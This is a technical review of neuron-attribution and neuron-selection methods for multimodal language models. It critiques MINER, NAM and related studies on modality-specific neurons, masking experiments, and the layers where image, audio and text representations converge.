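Pan and colleagues include this vector in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*. To predict the next token, a model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a large matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. The results, called logits, are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The final vector is a sum of everything the attention and FFN blocks have added, so it is possible to split the logit of a token $t$ into contributions from individual neurons (leaving aside a normalisation step). With $u_t$ for the token's row in the matrix, the contribution of neuron $n$ is

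$$s_n(t) = h_n\,(u_t \cdot v_n)$$

For instance, a neuron with an activation of 6 and a dot product of 0.01 adds 0.06 to the logit of "red". One with an activation of 0.5 and a dot product of 0.8 adds 0.4, so the less active neuron contributes more. Pan and colleagues calculated this score for every noun in a model's caption and ranked the neurons across all layers. Calculating the score requires little more than the activations from a normal run.

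The formula uses activations only at the last position, which is a drawback for research on modalities. A neuron in an early layer may detect the colour of a car at the image positions, and attention then carries that information to the question and on to the answer. That neuron could be essential, but the sum leaves out its activations on the image tokens.

Gradient times activation covers these indirect routes. The gradient $\partial y_t/\partial h_n$ is the rate at which the logit $y_t$ changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly, with all later layers taken into account. Multiplying it by the activation gives

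$$h_n\,\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial h_n}$$

which estimates how far the logit would fall if the activation were zero. Schwettmann and colleagues used this score to find their concept neurons. It works at any token position, and a single backward pass through the model produces the gradients for all neurons.

But the estimate can be badly wrong for large changes. Suppose the logit rises with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat. At an activation of 6, the gradient and the score are both zero, even though switching the neuron off would lower the logit. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over values between zero and the actual activation, but they require more passes through the model. The most direct method is to switch off each neuron in turn and measure the change, but in a model with 530,000 neurons this takes 530,000 runs for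 a single prediction.

*Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Fang, Bi and colleagues, presents NAM, a method meant to avoid gradients while still giving some credit for indirect effects. NAM is designed for models that generate both text and images. The paper reports results mainly for GILL, which passes the language model's final vector to the image generator Stable Diffusion. NAM identifies T-neurons, which matter for producing a word such as "dog", and I-neurons, which matter for producing a picture of a dog. "Modality-specific" here refers to the model's output, whereas in MINER it refers to the input.

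For an I-neuron, the calculation starts from a generated picture. A segmentation model marks the region that shows the dog, so the lawn behind it doesn't affect the result. A second tool then estimates how much each number in the language model's final vector influenced that region, giving a list of weights $R$. The neuron's direct contribution is $h_n\,(v_n \cdot R)$.

For a T-neuron, NAM uses the same projection onto a word's logit as Pan and colleagues, but counts it only for the word the neuron promotes most. Taken literally, this rule gives a neuron that promotes "dogs" slightly more than "dog" a direct contribution of zero for "dog".

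Both calculations miss any effect that passes through later layers. Fang and colleagues compensate for this with the size of the activation itself. With $s_n$ for the direct contribution, and sums over all neurons in all layers, the final score is

$$\hat{s}_n = \max\left\{\frac{e^{s_n}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\ \frac{e^{h_n}}{\sum_k e^{h_k}}\right\}$$

The score uses the larger of the two values rather than their sum because the activation is already a factor in the direct contribution. But the second term is the same for every word, so it brings back the problem of neuron C. A neuron that is extremely active regardless of the model's output can score high for "dog", "ship" and "horse".

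Fang and colleagues compared NAM with six other scores by measuring how well the words that each selected neuron promotes most matched the input image. For T-neurons, the match was 0.562 for NAM, 0.556 for activation alone, 0.543 for projection alone, 0.425 for gradient times activation, and 0.264 for the measured causal effect. NAM's lead over activation alone is far smaller than the reported spread of about 0.04 to 0.05.

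The comparison also favours methods that use the vocabulary, because it scores a neuron by the words its output vector promotes. A neuron can be vital to processing a picture of a dog without promoting any dog-related word. The low result for causal effect is best read as evidence that the neurons with the largest effects are hard to describe in words, not that measuring effects is a poor way to find important neurons.

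In another test, Fang and colleagues changed the output weights of the selected I-neurons until GILL drew, for example, a cat instead of a dog, and measured how large a change this took. They report that NAM needed a change nearly 15% smaller than the best competing method did. But in the three edits for which they give figures, the change was between 1.5% and 3.3% smaller.

T-neurons and I-neurons overlapped only partly, but in one example, a picture of a girl riding a horse, the same neuron ranked highest for both the word and the image.

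Even a perfect measure of how much a neuron contributes to "red" would not show whether the evidence came from the picture or the text. To find out, researchers have to calculate the contribution under different conditions and compare the results, as Fu and colleagues did with their text-only and image queries.

### A head-to-head test on emotions

The best direct comparison of selection scores concerns emotions in speech. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) tested Prob (which it calls LAP), LAPE, MAD and ConAct on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. It used five emotions from each of three emotional speech datasets, IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast.

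They played each model a clip and asked it to choose the speaker's emotion from a numbered list, shuffling the numbers every time so that a preference for "option 2" couldn't favour one emotion. They recorded gate activations only on clips that the model classified correctly. For each emotion and each score, they selected the top 0.5% of neurons, set them to zero and tested the model on held-out clips, with 200 per emotion in IEMOCAP and MELD and 500 per emotion in MSP-Podcast.

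The self-effect is the change in accuracy on the emotion whose neurons they switched off. The cross-effect is the average change on the other emotions. A good score should produce a large drop in the first and almost no change in the second. In this table, each cell gives the self-effect and then the cross-effect, in percentage points, averaged over the three collections:

| Score | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
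|---|---|---|---|
| Prob (LAP) | −7.62 / −7.33 | +0.27 / −0.55 | −34.62 / −35.30 |
| LAPE | +1.04 / +0.04 | −0.81 / −0.92 | −6.49 / −1.88 |
| MAD | −13.09 / +0.19 | −13.63 / −1.27 | −15.17 / −1.96 |
| ConAct | −13.50 / +1.75 | −11.65 / +0.44 | −14.63 / +0.70 |

Random sets of the same size changed accuracy by about half a point at most, on average.

Switching off the most frequently active neurons hurt accuracy on the other emotions as much as on the target. In Audio Flamingo 3, accuracy fell by about 35 points on both, to roughly the 20% expected from guessing. This is probably because the most frequently active neurons are active for every emotion, like neuron C, so the masks for anger and sadness contain many of the same neurons. If the researchers had tested only the target emotion, this would have looked like the most impressive result in the table.

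MAD and ConAct were much more selective. Qwen2.5-Omni normally gets about 46% of the clips right, so losing 13.5 points removes around half its advantage over guessing. Neither score is clearly better overall. ConAct had the larger gap between self-effect and cross-effect in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, while MAD had a slightly larger one in Kimi-Audio. The effect also varied a good deal with the recordings. With ConAct, the self-effect in Qwen2.5-Omni was −19.6 points on MELD but only −7.4 on MSP-Podcast.

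LAPE did surprisingly badly, given that it had worked well for languages. This is possibly because Zhao, Schuller and Sisman describe no activity threshold for it, and without one, selecting for low entropy favours neurons that are seldom active. Switching those off would change little, as happened in two of the three models. Emotions may also differ less than languages do in how often they activate each neuron.

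The results for ConAct, including the rise in accuracy on other emotions, could partly reflect a change in which answers the model tends to give, rather than a loss of the ability to recognize anger in audio. A model that becomes less likely to answer "anger" will get more angry clips wrong, but it will also stop mistaking some sad clips for angry ones. Amplifying the same neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni raised accuracy on the target emotion by 2.73 points and lowered it on the others by 0.60, but a shift toward answering with the target emotion would also explain that.

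This experiment tested emotion rather than modality, because every sample was a speech recording with the same written instruction, with no second modality to compare. The researchers also pooled audio and text positions, leaving out only padding and special markers. A neuron that was equally active for all audio would have scored close to zero on MAD and ConAct.

The result still counts against selecting modality-specific neurons by raw activity, because frequency failed for a reason that would apply to any set of conditions. It is weaker evidence about Mean and Max, since all four scores in the test use only frequency. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman also found that masking more neurons did more damage to the other emotions, and MINER usually masks 2%, four times the share they settled on. An equivalent test for modalities would use each score to select neurons for images, text and audio, switch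 off one group at a time, and measure the damage to all three modalities.

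## Aggregating the scores and selecting the neurons

A neuron's score on one photograph is weak evidence of how it handles images in general, so Huang and colleagues add up scores over many samples before selecting neurons. The choice of data makes a large difference. The mask from one pair of datasets produces MINER's headline result, a drop in the average from 0.56 to 0.24, while the mask from another dataset lowers it only to 0.51.

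### From single scores to the importance score matrix

Take one neuron and one sample. The neuron has a score for each token set, so a photograph with a question gives it a vector of three numbers, for the text, the special tokens and the image. The vectors of all neurons in all layers form a table for that sample. Adding up the tables for every sample in every dataset gives the importance score matrix (ISM):

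$$\mathrm{ISM}_{m,l,n} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{m,l,n}(x_{i,j})$$

Here $s_{m,l,n}(x_{i,j})$ is the score of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ for modality $m$, on sample $j$ of dataset $i$. With four modalities (text, special tokens, image and video) and 530,432 neurons, the matrix for Qwen2-VL has about 2.1 million entries.

Huang and colleagues describe only one normalisation, for the number of tokens in a set. The sum doesn't put samples, datasets or layers on a common scale, so large values dominate. Suppose neuron G scores 1 on each of 1,000 photographs, while neuron H scores 0.2 on 990 of them and 200 on the other ten. H's total is 2,198 and G's is 1,000, so H ranks higher even though G scores five times as much on 99% of the photographs.

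Large datasets dominate the totals in the same way, because each sample adds to them. Huang and colleagues limit this by using similar numbers of samples from each dataset, but some modalities occur in more datasets than others. For Qwen2-VL, they use TextVQA and COCO, which pair text with images, MSVD-QA, which pairs text with video, and MMLU, which is text only. Text is therefore in four datasets, images are in two and video is in one. If each dataset supplied the same number of samples, a neuron that scored 1 for every modality present would have a text total four times its video total.

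Averaging over the samples that contain a modality would solve this particular problem. Lin and colleagues average over tokens and then over samples. *SafeNexus* (2026), which looks for neurons that affect a model's safety, also averages over samples, although it defines a neuron as a single row of the gate or up matrix.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuPAT*, go further and rescale the scores within each layer. They wanted to teach a language model to process pictures without damaging its use of language, so they measured each neuron's importance on text-only inputs and on visual inputs. With $t$ and $v$ for the rescaled scores, they calculate two numbers:

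$$P = v - t, \qquad I = \frac{v+t}{2}$$

$P$ is the neuron's preference for visual inputs and $I$ is its overall importance. A neuron that scores 0.9 on both visual and text inputs has a preference of 0 and an importance of 0.9. One that scores 0.5 on visual inputs and 0.1 on text has a preference of 0.4 and an importance of 0.3. A ranking by visual score alone, as in MINER, would rank the first neuron higher even though it has no preference. However, rescaling within layers makes the top neurons of a layer that hardly matters to the output look as important as those of a vital layer.

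### The four selection rules

Huang and colleagues select the $K$ highest entries in the matrix, subject to one of four rules. Selecting 2% of 530,432 neurons means setting $K$ to 10,608.

- **Uniform** gives every modality the same quota in every layer.
- **LA-MU** (layer-adaptive, modality-uniform) gives every modality the same quota but lets its neurons come from any layer.
- **LU-MA** (layer-uniform, modality-adaptive) gives every layer the same quota but lets its entries come from any modality.
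- **Adaptive** takes the highest entries wherever they are.

| Rule | Quota | Entries selected | Fewest possible neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 94 per modality in each layer | 10,528 | 2,632 |
| LA-MU | 2,652 per modality | 10,608 | 2,652 |
| LU-MA | 378 per layer | 10,584 | 2,660 |
| Adaptive | none | 10,608 | 2,652 |

The rules differ in which scores they rank together. Uniform and LA-MU rank image scores only against other image scores, so it doesn't matter that text totals include more samples. LU-MA and Adaptive rank the scores from all modalities together, which gives text an advantage because more of the datasets contain it. Adding video data can then push image neurons out of the mask without changing how the model processes images. Under Adaptive and LA-MU, layers with larger activations also have more neurons selected.

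Newer studies use versions of these rules. Fu and colleagues rank all the neurons in the language model and take the top 50, 100 or 1,000 separately for text-only, image and combined queries, which amounts to LA-MU. *SafeNexus* keeps the top neurons within each layer.

Jin and colleagues also let the number of neurons vary by layer, but they select the smallest group that accounts for 80% of a layer's total importance. If five neurons have importances of 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5, the first two are enough. If each has an importance of 20, four are needed. With this rule, nobody has to set the number of neurons per layer in advance, but it can select a very large share of the model's neurons.

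They compared this with using the same ratio in every layer. Letting the ratio vary raised the average on three language benchmarks from 53.78 to 54.41, and on three multimodal ones from 72.23 to 72.73. Assigning the roles at random gave 50.34 and 70.60, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right neurons, and varying the ratio added about half a point. The experiment tested which neurons to update in training, which is a different question from which ones a finished model depends on.

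Studies of language-specific neurons mostly use thresholds instead of quotas. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) starts with the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE (entropy) scores, then applies Tang and colleagues' activity threshold twice. The first pass discards rarely active neurons, and the second assigns each remaining neuron to every language in which it passes the threshold, so one neuron can belong to several languages. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) applies the same kind of two-step check to the lowest-scoring 1% to 5%.

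Thresholds could select 5,000 neurons for text and 500 for video, depending on how the activity is distributed. LA-MU would select 2,652 for each, even if only the first few hundred video neurons mattered. However, the groups that thresholds produce are harder to compare when their sizes differ, because switching off more neurons usually does more damage. Entropy also depends on which languages are compared. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) therefore distinguishes LAPE, applied to fixed sets of languages, from a method based on the 90th percentile of activation, which does not depend on the set.

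All four MINER rules select only neurons with high scores. If the activation is the product of the gate and "up" values, a neuron could respond to images with a large negative value and never be selected. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) takes negative activations into account. In one experiment, it separates English neurons with a positive average activation on English text from those with a negative average, and compares 68 neurons from each group.

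### When one neuron fills several quotas

The rules select entries in the matrix, not neurons, and each neuron has four entries. A neuron that scores high for text, images and video can account for three of the selected entries but adds only one neuron to the mask.

The mask could therefore be much smaller than planned. If the same neurons ranked highest for all four modalities, LA-MU would produce a mask of 2,652 neurons, or 0.5% of the model. The true figure for "2% of neurons" could thus be anywhere between 0.5% and 2%. Huang and colleagues found that masking 1% had minimal impact while masking 5% nearly destroyed performance, so if two selection rules differ in overlap, the effect of mask size could easily be mistaken for a difference in their quality. The overlap should at least not exaggerate MINER's advantage over the random masks, provided these contain the full 2%.

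The large overlap that Jin and colleagues report between neurons important to text and neurons important to visual inputs is barely more than chance would produce. In most layers the largest group is neurons important to both, with about 45% of the total, compared with around 20% for each kind of input alone. Each list therefore contains about 65% of all neurons, and two unrelated lists of that length would share about 42% (0.65 × 0.65). The reported overlap isn't much help in predicting how far two lists of the top 0.5% would coincide.

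Some researchers keep only the neurons that modalities share. *SafeNexus* keeps safety neurons that appear in all three of its lists, for text, images and audio, and Lin and colleagues keep neurons that appear in the lists for both sound and text. MINER merges its lists, so its mask includes both shared neurons and neurons from a single list. Reporting the size of each intersection would show how many are shared.

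### MINER's grid of scores and rules

Huang and colleagues tested ten combinations of scores with each rule and measured performance after masking, so a lower number means more damage. Random masks left performance at 0.89 or 0.90.

| Score | Uniform | LU-MA | LA-MU | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prob | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Max | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
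| Attn-K | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Attn-Q | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| ½ Mean, ½ Max | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| ½ Attn-K, ½ Attn-Q | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| ¼ Mean, ¼ Max, ½ Attn-K | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| ¼ Mean, ¼ Max, ½ Attn-Q | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| All five equally | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Most of these masks do little harm, with 37 of the 40 cells between 0.80 and 0.90. Combining all five scores leaves 0.86 to 0.90, and with the Adaptive rule the result is the same as for a random mask. A random mask is also easy to beat, since Zhao and colleagues' study of cultures also found that switching off random neurons changed little.

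Huang and colleagues conclude that LA-MU works best and Uniform worst. The grid gives some support to the claim about LA-MU, which has the lowest value in five of the ten rows. But four of those rows are Mean, Attn-K, Attn-Q and the combination of the last two, which are nearly the same score, so they are closer to one result than to four independent ones.

The ranking of the rules also depends on how one summarises the columns:

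- By the average of each column, Adaptive does the most damage (0.80) and Uniform the least (0.855), with LA-MU at 0.84.
- Leaving out the row with the 0.17, LA-MU does the most damage (0.84) and Adaptive the least (0.87).
- By the lowest single value, Adaptive comes first again and LA-MU third.

None of these supports both parts of the conclusion. The differences are also small compared with the unexplained variation in the results. Attn-K and Attn-Q give almost identical results alone, yet swapping one for the other in a mixture with Mean and Max changes the result from 0.76 to 0.81 under LA-MU. So a gap of three or four points between two rules is weak evidence that one is better.

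The 0.17 is very odd. Because the attention-weighted scores are close to the mean, several rows amount to tests of how much weight to give the maximum. Under Adaptive, performance is 0.89 with no weight on it, 0.80 or 0.84 with a quarter, 0.17 with a half and 0.85 with all of it. It is possible for a mixture to select neurons that neither score would pick alone. Suppose there is room for one neuron, and the candidates have these values:

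- X has a mean of 10 and a maximum of 11.
- Y has a mean of 1 and a maximum of 20.
- Z has a mean of 8 and a maximum of 18.

The mean selects X, the maximum selects Y, and an equal mixture of the two selects Z. The mixture could have added a few neurons with extreme activations to the mask, and these could have caused the collapse. An error in a single run could also have caused it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a repeat on other samples or a list of the selected neurons.

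The grid's scores almost certainly come from TextVQA, the only benchmark on which the unmasked Qwen2-VL scores 0.90 (it scores 0.69 on MMLU and 0.51 on MSVD-QA). They are therefore not directly comparable with the headline figures, which start from an average of 0.56.

It is harder to tell which recipe produced the main results. The default settings use separate sets for text and special tokens, include neurons for all modalities in the mask, and use zero as the replacement value, but they don't specify the score weights or the selection rule. In the main results, a mask from TextVQA alone leaves TextVQA accuracy at 0.75. The closest value in the grid is 0.76, under LA-MU with half the weight on Attn-K, which would fit the preference for LA-MU. But a mask from all four datasets leaves accuracy at 0.82, which matches the cell for mean and maximum under LU-MA. The recipe can't be determined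 from these accuracies, but the published code may specify it.

### Which data the mask comes from

Huang and colleagues built a separate mask for every possible combination of datasets, 15 for Qwen2-VL and 7 for Qwen2-Audio. They report that adding datasets can improve the mask, and they highlight many individual results where it did more damage. The averages go the other way. This table shows mean performance by the number of datasets, with the range in brackets:

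| Datasets in the mask | Qwen2-VL (0.56 unmasked) | Qwen2-Audio (0.69 unmasked) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.37 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.34 (0.31 to 0.36) |
| Two | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.50) | 0.39 (0.39 to 0.40) |
| Three | 0.44 (0.41 to 0.48) | 0.41 |
| Four | 0.46 | – |

In both models, masks built from more datasets did less damage on average. The most striking case is the mask from MSVD-QA alone, which left Qwen2-VL with an average score of 0.25, compared with 0.46 for the mask from all four datasets. COCO captions have half the weight in this average, because it includes three measures of caption quality and one number for each of the other datasets. The gap remains when each dataset counts once, with averages of 0.31 for the MSVD-QA mask, 0.55 for the combined mask and 0.63 with no mask.

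Huang and colleagues attribute the strength of the MSVD-QA mask to the dataset's varied questions, which relate closely to the videos, in contrast to COCO's fixed prompt. As evidence, they note that adding COCO to MSVD-QA raised accuracy on MSVD-QA from 0.32 to 0.52, slightly above the unmasked 0.51, while adding the varied questions of MMLU lowered it to 0.31.

Text diversity may contribute something, but other rows of the same results show that it can't be the main reason. MMLU has varied text, but its mask did the least damage of the four single-dataset masks (0.51), while the COCO mask, with its fixed prompt, did much more (0.36). TextVQA has varied questions that relate to the pictures, yet adding it to MSVD-QA weakened the mask, from 0.25 to 0.41.

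A different pattern fits Qwen2-VL better. The two masks that include videos but no photographs left 0.24 and 0.25, while all six that include both left between 0.41 and 0.50. This could be a side effect of the quotas. If the formula uses the number of modalities present in the data, MSVD-QA alone has three (text, special tokens and video), and LA-MU gives each a quota of 3,536 neurons. Adding photographs brings the number to four and cuts each quota to 2,652.

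Overlap between the photograph and video neurons would make this worse. If the two lists were identical, the mask would contain at most 7,956 neurons, or 1.5% of the model instead of 2%. That would be easy to check by counting the neurons in each mask.

Quotas can't fully explain the effect, because it also occurs when no new modality is added. In Qwen2-Audio, the mask from LibriSpeech left 0.34 and the one from VocalSound left 0.36, but the joint mask left 0.39. The pattern is similar for COCO and MSVD-QA, where the separate masks left 0.36 and 0.25 and the joint mask left 0.50. If one dataset's larger scores simply dominated the sum, the joint mask should do about as much damage as one of the separate masks. It does less than either, which suggests that the sum favours neurons that score fairly high on both datasets over those at the very top for one. Huang and colleagues consider something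 similar when they mention conflicts between datasets.

The combined masks may also be better, and damage may be the wrong measure of quality. The mask from MSVD-QA cut accuracy on TextVQA to 0.38, whereas the mask selected on TextVQA only cut it to 0.75. Switching off a good set of video neurons shouldn't harm the reading of signs in photographs more than switching off a set chosen for that task. If the MSVD-QA mask includes neurons that the model needs for everything, adding more data might remove them and make the mask less damaging.

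### Choices to fix in advance

Ten combinations of scores, four rules and 15 combinations of datasets make 600 possible masks for Qwen2-VL alone, before anyone varies the size. With so many options, one of them is likely to do a lot of damage. The headline drop to 0.24 is the largest of the 15 in the main results, whose average is 0.40. For Qwen2-Audio the headline is 0.31 and the average is 0.37. Huang and colleagues publish all the combinations, which is to their credit, but a researcher who wants to test a claim about modality-specific neurons should settle the following before running the test:

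- **The data.** This includes the datasets, the number of samples per modality, and separate samples for selecting neurons and for testing the mask. Lin and colleagues selected the neurons for their deactivation tests on 20% of the samples and tested on the rest. Splitting has a price, since that left them with as few as eight recordings for some labels.
- **The scale.** Researchers should decide whether to sum or average over samples, and whether to normalise by dataset, layer or modality. It is worth checking that removing the few samples with the largest scores doesn't change the ranking much.
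- **The score and the rule.** The weights, the selection rule and the number of modalities in the formula all need to be explicit. Choosing neurons by two methods is a useful check. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares its selection with LAPE's and concludes that the neurons chosen by both are the most effective.
- **The size.** Huang and colleagues settled on 2% after comparing the damage at several sizes. Lin and colleagues instead repeated their deactivation test at 14 settings and reported how many neurons each mask contained after merging the lists, from 2 to about 500,000. A curve like this shows whether a result depends on one convenient size.
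- **The random masks.** They should contain as many distinct neurons as the real mask does after overlap, preferably with the same number in each layer. Lin and colleagues used five random sets of matching size for each comparison, and in one steering experiment on emotions they also matched the number per layer.

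## Finding the layers where modalities converge

From the positions of the neurons they selected, Huang and colleagues conclude that different modalities "primarily converge in the lower layers". Other researchers place convergence in the middle of the network or near its end. They disagree less than it seems, because "converge" can mean four different things. Take the photograph of the parked car and the question about its colour:

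- **Neuron location** concerns which layers contain the neurons that score high for images or text.
- **Similarity** concerns the layers in which the vectors for the picture resemble those for the words "a red car".
- **Movement** concerns the layers in which attention copies the colour from the image positions to the question, or from the question to the last position.
- **Read-out** concerns the layer from which one can decode the answer "red" at the last position.

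Image information can reach the text tokens in one layer, and the answer can become readable in a different one. For example, attention might copy an object's colour to the question's tokens in layer 3, in a form very different from the vector for "red", and the answer "red" might become readable only in layer 20.

### Where the selected neurons are

In both Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio, most of the modality-specific neurons that MINER finds are in the early layers, and a small group is in the last layers. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the modalities converge early. They cite Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), who also placed the interaction between modalities mainly in the early layers.

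Counting neurons by layer can't show where modalities converge. Suppose layer 2 contains 500 neurons selected for images and 500 selected for text. If no neuron is in both groups, the layer may be processing the two inputs separately. If the groups are identical, the same neurons are active on both inputs, but they might still respond to a picture of a car and to the word "car" in unrelated ways.

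The counts also depend on the selection rule. Apart from differences in overlap, only LA-MU and Adaptive, the two rules that favour layers with large activations, can concentrate the counts in the shallow layers.

There is some evidence that this matters. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer of Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from the same family, moves the tokens' vectors. Text vectors moved a long way in layer 1 (about 130 units), very little between layers 4 and 20, and then increasingly far, reaching about 140 units in the last layer. The layers with large changes roughly match those where Huang and colleagues found their neurons. The match is loose because these changes include the effect of attention, and the last layers have the largest changes but only a few of the neurons. Still, it would be worth rescaling the scores within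 each layer, as Jin and colleagues did, before interpreting the distribution. The selection criterion also matters, since the concept neurons that Lin and colleagues found for both sound and text are in later layers.

Huo and colleagues had earlier counted neurons specific to visual domains, such as medicine or driving, in each layer of LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. The counts changed direction twice in the language model, once in the middle and once near the output, and the researchers proposed three stages to explain this:

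1. The first layers align the image features with the model's space for words. The number of domain-specific neurons peaks as the features enter this shared space.
2. The next layers process the features in a more general form, and the number falls sharply.
3. The last layers produce the response, and the number rises again.

In this account, a fall in the number of specialised neurons means the model is treating its inputs more alike. If the same reasoning applies to MINER's counts, the more general processing happens after the shallow layers. But Huo and colleagues compared different kinds of pictures with each other, so their counts can't establish where pictures and text converge.

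### Where pictures, sounds and words look alike

Huang and colleagues also used t-SNE, a method that draws vectors with thousands of numbers as points on a page. They plotted the token vectors of VocalSound prompts at several depths of Qwen2-Audio for three versions of the model: intact, without the selected neurons, and with only the selected neurons left on.

In deeper layers, the audio points extend "tentacles" towards the points of other modalities. The researchers call this **semantic probing** and suggest that the model aligns specific key information while leaving most of the audio space where it is. The text points start as round clusters and stretch into strips, with the special tokens at the front. The researchers call this **semantic telomeres**, after the caps at the ends of chromosomes. They say the causes of both patterns are unclear.

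How much these patterns mean depends on how t-SNE works. For each vector $x_i$, it calculates how strongly every other vector $x_j$ counts as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

It then arranges the points on the page so that each point keeps similar neighbours. The method adjusts $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours.

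Points that are close on the page are therefore usually close in the model as well. If many audio tokens had text tokens as their nearest neighbours, a good plot would show it. Large distances are much less reliable. With $\sigma_i = 1$, the numerator is 0.61 at a distance of 1, about $10^{-22}$ at a distance of 10 and about $10^{-87}$ at a distance of 20. The last two are practically zero, so a cluster that is twice as far away as another in the model won't necessarily be drawn twice as far away. The size of a cluster doesn't mean much either, because t-SNE adjusts $\sigma_i$ to how crowded the vectors are.

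The tentacles may have a mundane explanation. Successive moments of a recording often have similar vectors, and t-SNE tends to draw a chain of similar vectors as a strand, which may point towards the text by chance. Each layer is also plotted separately, so a longer strand in a deeper layer doesn't show that the audio vectors have moved closer to the text. If the recording comes before the prompt, the audio tokens can't attend to the prompt, so the "probing" would be a resemblance rather than an interaction. The special tokens might appear at the end of a strip because they are next to the text in the prompt.

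It is more informative to compare distances between the original vectors, as Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, did. Their hypothesis, which takes its name from a theory about the brain, is that a model gives inputs with the same meaning similar vectors in its middle layers, whether they are pictures, sounds or text. With $h_x$ for the vector of a photograph, $h_c$ for its caption and $h_u$ for an unrelated caption, they tested whether

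$$\cos(h_x, h_c) > \cos(h_x, h_u)$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They used 1,000 captioned photographs in LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, and 1,000 short sounds with labels such as "duck quacking" in SALMONN, an audio-language model. On average, matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones in the intermediate layers of all three models.

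This is a fairly weak kind of convergence, because the test is relative. Suppose a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with another, while captions have a cosine similarity of 0.80 with each other. The photograph passes the test even though pictures and captions occupy separate regions. The Semantic Hub hypothesis is therefore compatible with plots in which the modalities form separate clusters.

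Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model can use the resemblance. They gave Chameleon pictures with two colours and replaced the vectors at one colour's positions with vectors built from the output vectors of colour words. In the best layers, the model named the new colour and still named the untouched one correctly in more than 80% of the 48 cases. The untouched colour is a useful control because an intervention that only made the model more likely to say "green" would often have made that answer wrong too. In SALMONN, adding the difference between the vectors for two animal words to the vectors in layer 13 changed the model's answer about whether an animal it had heard was a mammal. So later layers can work with word-like vectors in place of pictures and sounds, but it is less clear whether they normally rely on such vectors.

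Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found a later and less complete convergence. They wrote five tasks in two forms, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words, and gave them to Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. For each form, they looked for a circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and attention heads that preserved over 80% of the model's performance. (An attention head is one of several units in a layer that each calculate their own attention weights.)

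The two circuits for a task shared only 18% of their components on average. Corrected for chance, the overlap was close to zero at the positions of the picture or list, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position. By this measure, convergence depends on the position in the sequence as well as on the layer. The parts of the circuits at the question and the last position were largely interchangeable, so different components seem to do similar work there.

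The vectors at the image positions came to resemble their text counterparts only in later layers. Nikankin and colleagues argue that this is too late to help the model process the tokens that follow. To test this, they copied the image vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, which closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the picture and text versions.

Comparing the two modalities at the same layer may understate their alignment. Krojer and colleagues (2026), cited by Shanbhag and colleagues, found that image vectors entering the language model resemble text vectors from its later layers more than those from its early ones. The image encoder has already combined information from across the picture, while text vectors gain context as they pass through the language model. Part of the alignment in later layers could therefore come from the text vectors gaining context.

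### Where information moves between positions

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* shows most clearly which layers information moves through. Its experiments use about 5,500 questions about photographs, most of which the models answered correctly, and analyse only the correct answers. The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. The researchers applied attention knockout to nine neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the relative change in the probability of the answer. A fall from 0.90 to 0.36, for example, is a change of −60%.

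Blocking the question's access to the image lowered the probability most in layers 0 to 4, by about 60% on average. For four of the six kinds of question, it also fell by about 21% around layer 10. To find out what the model was transferring, the researchers blocked the objects in the question separately from the rest of the picture. The early fall came mainly from blocking the rest of the picture, and the later one mainly from blocking the relevant objects. The question's tokens seem to receive a general impression of the scene first and then the details they need. This fits Kaduri and colleagues' finding that the tokens of a generic instruction can hold a rough description of a photograph.

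In the middle layers, information then moves from the question to the last position. Blocking this route lowered the probability by up to about 30% for questions about an object's attributes. Blocking the direct route from the image to the last position had little effect on most questions. Three other LLaVA models showed similar stages.

The layer numbers are approximate, because a block centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. The picture may still matter even when the effect in a later layer is small, since the question's tokens may already hold the visual information needed for the answer.

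The timetable is compatible with the late similarity that Nikankin and colleagues found, because information about the picture can leave the image positions before the vectors there resemble those of text. If it does, the question's tokens receive it in a form the model can use less easily, which would help explain why moving the aligned vectors to earlier layers improves accuracy.

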